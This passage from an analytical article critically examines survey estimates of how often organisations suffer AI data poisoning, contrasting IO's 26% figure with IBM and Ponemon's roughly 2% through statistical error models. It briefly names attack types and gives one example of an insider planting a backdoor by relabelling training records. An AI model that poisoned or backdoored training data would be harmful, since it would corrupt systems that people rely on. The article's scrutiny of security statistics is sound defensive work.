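IO has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that helps companies comply with security standards. One of these is ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, which IO's chief executive recommends in the press release. This interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and Censuswide follows the Market Research Society's code of conduct, but IO does not describe any attempt to confirm that the reported attacks took place.

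SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) nevertheless presented the result as a sign that poisoning was more common than previously thought, citing an article in Infosecurity Magazine. Publications that report the 26% figure may all be relying on the same survey.

### Testing the same respondents' answers about fines

Nobody can check the answers about poisoning directly, but respondents also answered a more concrete question about how much their business had been fined over the past 12 months for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. According to Muncaster, 41% reported fines of up to £250,000, 19% reported between £251,001 and £500,000, and 11% reported more than that, so 71% reported a fine in total.

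This is far more than other evidence suggests. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers only organisations that had suffered a breach, and 32% of those breaches led to a fine. If each breach has a 32% chance of leading to a fine, an organisation with three breaches in a year has a 69% chance of receiving at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.32)^3 \approx 0.69$$

A typical organisation in IO's survey would therefore have needed more than three breaches in a year, although only 31% of respondents reported any data breach. Some fines may have been for other violations of data protection rules, but such fines would have to be extremely common to make up the difference.

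Official penalties also suggest that the survey figures are too high. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes its fines and imposes at most a few dozen in a typical year. If British respondents answered like the whole sample, about 1,420 of the 2,000 reported a fine. Some may have counted penalties from foreign regulators, payment card companies or customers with strict contracts, and several may have worked for the same company. Together, these explanations still seem unlikely to account for such a large gap.

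The 2024 result is even stranger, because no respondents said that their business had avoided a fine. Muncaster welcomes the rise from 0% to 29% the following year as heartening, but a survey in which every company had been fined should have raised doubts about the question or the sample.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Only 15% of respondents chose "supply chain compromise" from a list of incidents, but 61% said yes when asked whether an incident caused by a supplier or partner had affected their business. Only 20% said that none of their data had been compromised, although most had not reported a data breach. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since some of those without a reported breach may have lost data through ransomware or a cloud breach, but they suggest that respondents applied the categories loosely.

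Some of the changes from 2024 are also too large to be chance. The share of respondents who named "tech sprawl", or having too many separate software tools, as a challenge rose from 1% to 35%. The 2024 survey was smaller and, according to Muncaster, included Australia, but dropping one country could hardly explain such a jump. A change in the questionnaire or in who answered it is a more likely explanation.

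A fine is much easier to recognise than poisoned training data because the organisation gets a letter from a regulator and has to pay. If many respondents were wrong about fines, their answers about poisoning are at least as doubtful.

### How wrong answers could produce 26%

The earlier example of 1,000 organisations, with its missed and mistaken reports, follows a general formula. If $P$ is the true share of victims, $s$ is the share of victims who say yes, and $f$ is the share of non-victims who say yes, the reported share is

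$$R = sP + f(1 - P)$$

Suppose that 2% of organisations are victims and half of them know it. Correct yes answers then account for one percentage point of the 26% result. The other 25 points must come from the 98% who are not victims, so about 25.5% of them (25/98) must have wrongly answered yes.

In a survey of 3,001 people, that would mean 60 victims, of whom 30 said yes, and about 750 non-victims who said yes by mistake. Only one in 26 of the organisations counted as victims would actually have been attacked. If only one in ten victims knew of the attack, instead of half, the share of non-victims who would have to say yes by mistake would rise only to 26.3%.

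Rearranging the formula gives the true share for any assumed rate of mistaken answers:

$$P = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

The table uses the reported 26% and again assumes that half of the victims say yes:

| Non-victims who wrongly say yes | True share of victims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 25.5% | 2% |
| 26% | 0% |

The survey result is therefore consistent with anything from no victims to more than half of all organisations. If nobody answered yes by mistake, 26% would be an underestimate. The estimate is also sensitive to the error rate in the lower half of the table, where raising that rate from 20% to 25% cuts the estimated true share from 20% to 4%.

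An error rate of 25% would be very high for a clear question, but the answers about fines suggest that it is possible in this survey. If 5% of the businesses had received a fine and all of them said so, 69% of the others must have wrongly reported one. The 69% rate can't be applied to the question about poisoning, because the two questions had different formats.

A pollster could estimate the error rate by adding an invented type of attack to the list. If 22% of respondents claimed to have experienced the invented attack, 22% of non-victims wrongly reported poisoning, and 50% of actual victims reported it, the true share of victims would be (26 − 22) / (50 − 22), or 14%. Asking which model the attacker poisoned and how the organisation found out would also help, because respondents who had misunderstood the term would probably struggle to answer. IO's publications mention neither check.

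### A study of 600 breached organisations

The figure of about 2% comes from the Ponemon Institute, which studies data breaches for IBM every year. For the 2025 edition, it studied 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It conducted 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches and their costs, such as security, finance and business managers.

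This edition asked about attacks on AI for the first time. According to IBM, 13% of the organisations traced their breach to a security incident in one of their AI systems. These organisations then reported what kind of incident it was:

| Type of AI incident | Share of organisations with an AI-related breach |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise, including apps and plug-ins | 30% |
| Model inversion | 24% |
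| Model evasion | 21% |
| Prompt injection | 17% |
| Data poisoning | 15% |

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct the private data it learned from. Poisoning was the least common of the five. Multiplying the two shares gives

$$0.13 \times 0.15 = 0.0195$$

or about 2% of all the organisations. In absolute terms, about 78 organisations had an AI-related breach and about 12 of them reported poisoning. A few misclassified cases would noticeably change the result.

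A further 8% of organisations, or about 48, did not know whether their breach involved an AI incident. If poisoning was as common among them as in the known AI breaches, it would add about seven cases and raise the total to 3%. Even if all 48 had suffered poisoning, the total would be 10%, well below 26%.

Muncaster treats this kind of uncertainty differently. In discussing shadow AI (AI that employees use without permission), he cites the 11% of the organisations IBM studied that were unsure whether they had suffered an incident and concludes "that they probably did". Some probably had, but others may have been unsure because they had never checked.

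Ponemon's researchers spoke to several people at each organisation about a specific, known event, and listed data poisoning as a separate option from prompt injection and evasion. This makes some misunderstandings less likely than in an online poll. But the researchers relied on what interviewees told them, and IBM acknowledges that respondents may not have answered accurately or truthfully.

The organisations were not a random sample either. IBM warns that margins of error and confidence intervals cannot be applied to the results, and that it did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, which might suffer fewer attacks but might also notice more of them.

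IBM sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest too. It nevertheless described security incidents involving AI as limited for now.

### What a breach study leaves out

The 2% is a share of only those organisations that had already suffered a data breach. The headline of IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) omits this, so readers could easily mistake the 13% for a share of all organisations. If three in ten organisations suffer a breach in a given year, 2% of those is 0.6% of all organisations.

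However, that calculation includes only poisoning that formed part of a breach. IBM defines a breach as an event that may put confidential records at risk, and the study covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. A hospital employee who relabels 85 patient records to plant a backdoor does not expose them to an outsider, so the attack would not qualify the hospital for the study, however much harm the model then caused. The share of organisations with poisoned models could therefore be much higher than the study implies.

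The organisations may also have missed poisoning in the AI systems the survey covered. IBM reports that only 30% had robust validation of training data, while 32% regularly audited their models and 23% tested them with simulated attacks. If only organisations with data validation could notice poisoning, and the others suffered it equally often, the 12 known cases would imply a total of about 40, or 6.7% of the sample.

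Of the organisations with an AI incident, 26% traced it to a model trained in-house, 26% to an open-source model, 29% to a supplier's online service, and 19% to a supplier's model running on their own computers. If the 12 poisoning cases were distributed in the same way, only about three involved a model that the organisation had trained itself. In the others, the organisation might have inadvertently poisoned the model by fine-tuning it on bad data, or it might have learned of the attack from a supplier or outside researcher.

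### The 2026 edition

The next edition found more breaches involving AI. Ponemon studied 602 organisations that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The law firm Baker Donelson puts the figure at 21% in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

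IBM's announcement does not include the number of these breaches that involved poisoning, but its figures allow an upper limit. The most common causes were compromised apps, plug-ins and connections between programs, at 27%, and badly configured cloud systems, also at 27%. If poisoning was on the same list, its share was no higher than 27%, so at most 5.7% of the breached organisations (27% of 21%), or about 34, reported it. If the share had stayed at 15%, the total would be 3.2%, or about 19 organisations.

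The increase from 13% to 21% may overstate the rise in attacks on AI. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, and more of them may have been using AI in the later period, which would give attackers more targets. The categories may also have changed, since cloud misconfiguration was not among the five types published in 2025. If the earlier study would not have counted those cases under any type, they could account for up to 5.7 of the eight additional percentage points.

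Baker Donelson lists data poisoning among the most expensive attacks on AI. This ranking does not measure how common poisoning is, and the average cost may be based on very few cases. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives average losses of $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection. These figures cover the whole breach, including investigation, lost business and fines, so they do not show how much damage a poisoned model does by making wrong predictions.

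IBM traces many of the AI-related breaches to familiar weaknesses in the surrounding software rather than flaws in a particular model. Of the organisations that had such a breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. An attacker who gets into a poorly protected system might be able to change training data, but stealing it is usually simpler and brings a quicker profit.

### Comparing 26% with 2%

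Timing cannot explain much of the difference between the two 2025 figures. IO's respondents described roughly August 2024 to August 2025, and IBM's breaches occurred between March 2024 and February 2025, so the periods overlap by about half a year. Poisoning would have had to increase enormously after February 2025 to account for the difference.

Both figures could be right if poisoning rarely leads to a data breach. Suppose that 26% of IBM's 600 organisations, or 156, had experienced poisoning during the year. Only about 12 reported it as part of an AI-related breach, so in the other 144, or 92%, the poisoning would have been unconnected with such a breach. This is possible, since altering data and stealing it are different crimes. But those 144 organisations would also have had to notice an attack that exposed no records and did not interrupt their business.

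Different definitions and mistaken answers are a simpler explanation. IO's respondents each ticked a box about a whole year of incidents, so someone with a loose understanding of "AI data poisoning" could report their organisation as a victim. IBM's 2% includes only organisations that had a confirmed breach, connected it with an AI system and identified poisoning as one of the causes. Each of these requirements probably removes some mistaken reports, though it also removes genuine cases.

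The formula for mistaken answers also puts tighter limits on IBM's result. If half of the victims reported poisoning, the true share among breached organisations would be 3.9% with no mistaken answers and zero with an error rate of 1.95%. Even if only one victim in five reported it, the true share would be at most about 10%. These limits apply only to poisoning that was part of a breach.

### Surveys about other attacks and about worry

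Many widely quoted figures about AI and security do not measure attacks on training data. IBM's headline figure for 2026 is that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI. According to Baker Donelson, 45% of these attacks involved deepfakes, 19% AI-enabled malware and 19% AI-generated phishing. Attackers can imitate a bank director's voice, for example, without access to the bank's own models.

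IBM reports that 62% of the AI-driven attacks targeted critical infrastructure, with the highest concentration in financial services and energy. This shows that criminals use AI against banks, but not that they often poison banks' models.

Figures can also change meaning when people repeat them. IBM's "one in four" is a share of malicious breaches, but Baker Donelson writes that more than one in four organisations experienced an attack that used AI, which sounds like a claim about organisations in general. Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, and not all of those breaches were malicious. In the 2025 edition, human error and IT failures caused 49% of the breaches.

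Other surveys measure concern. In a 2026 survey by the security company Thales, 70% of companies considered AI the biggest risk to their data, according to Techzine's *70 percent of organizations see AI as the biggest data risk*. Much of that concern was about giving AI systems broad access to company data. The figure does not show how many companies have been attacked, because a company can worry about an attack it has never experienced.

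The table shows how much the questions and the groups behind the percentages differ:

| Study | Participants | What they reported | Group that the percentage refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO, 2025 | 3,001 security managers in the UK and US | AI data poisoning in the past year | All respondents | 26% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations | A breach involving an AI model or application | Breached organisations | 13% |
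| IBM, 2025 | The same organisations | Data poisoning | Organisations with an AI-related breach | 15% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 breached organisations | A breach involving an AI model or application | Breached organisations | More than 20% |
| IBM, 2026 | The same organisations | Attackers' use of AI | Malicious breaches | About 25% |
| Thales, 2026, in Techzine | Companies | A belief that AI is the most significant data security risk | Companies surveyed | 70% |

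Only the first and third rows measure data poisoning. The 15% in the third row is a share of about 78 organisations, all of which had already reported an attack on their AI, so it is not directly comparable with IO's 26%, although the two figures look fairly close.

### Figures for finance and healthcare

IO published separate pages with some of its 2025 results for finance and healthcare, but neither gives a figure for data poisoning. On the finance page, IO (2025) says that the sector's results come from over 130 security professionals. The healthcare page from IO does not state the number of respondents. The table compares some of the answers with those of the full sample:

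| Answer | All respondents | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced AI data poisoning | 26% | No figure | No figure |
| Experienced phishing | 30% | 43% | 32% |
| Affected by an incident at a supplier or partner | 61% | 51% | 55% |
| Received a data protection fine | 71% | 76% | 70% |
| Adopted AI too quickly | 54% | 53% | 52% |

IO's healthcare page does not include poisoning among the five types of incident it describes as widespread or common, which range from data breaches (37%) to network intrusions (22%). If healthcare organisations had reported poisoning as often as the full sample did, it would have ranked above both cloud breaches (25%) and network intrusions. Its absence is weak evidence that the healthcare figure was lower, since IO may have chosen to write about other things. The page's discussion of AI concentrates on misinformation, phishing and staff who use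 AI tools without permission.

A published figure for finance would also be imprecise. If 26% of 130 respondents reported poisoning, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{130}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points, so the true share of such answers could be anywhere from about 18% to 34%. If healthcare had the same number of respondents, a difference between the two sectors would have to exceed about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. And this margin, like the one for the full sample, ignores mistaken answers. The doubts about fines apply here too, since 76% of the finance respondents reported receiving one.

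Ponemon's sample is even less suited to comparing the sectors. In 2025, 14% of its organisations (about 84) were banks, insurers or investment companies, and 2% (about 12) were hospitals or clinics. If poisoning was as common in each sector as in the full sample, the study would contain one or two financial cases and probably no healthcare cases.

Finding no cases among 12 healthcare organisations would reveal very little. Even if the 12 were a random sample and noticed every attack, a true rate of 22% would still produce no cases about 5% of the time:

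$$(1 - 0.22)^{12} \approx 0.05$$

IBM also publishes separate results for healthcare, but the available figures cover ordinary breaches. Its *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026) puts the average cost of a healthcare breach at $6.64 million and lists phishing, supply chain compromise and social engineering as the top ways attackers get in. Healthcare organisations took an average of 220 days to identify a breach and another 72 to contain it.

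Such delays complicate survey questions about the past 12 months. If a hospital takes 220 days to notice an attack, a survey in December would miss attacks that began after about late May, but might include some from the previous year. These two errors roughly cancel out when the number of attacks is stable, but when attacks are increasing, the survey figure is too low. Poisoned training data could take longer to find than a breach, because no stolen records turn up for sale and no attacker demands a ransom.

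At a poisoning rate of 2%, researchers would need to study about 500 breached hospitals and clinics to expect ten cases, enough for a useful healthcare figure. If healthcare still made up only 2% of the sample, the full study would need 25,000 organisations. Surveying hospitals directly would be far more practical, but researchers would need to ask about poisoning that did not involve a data breach and find a way to check the answers.
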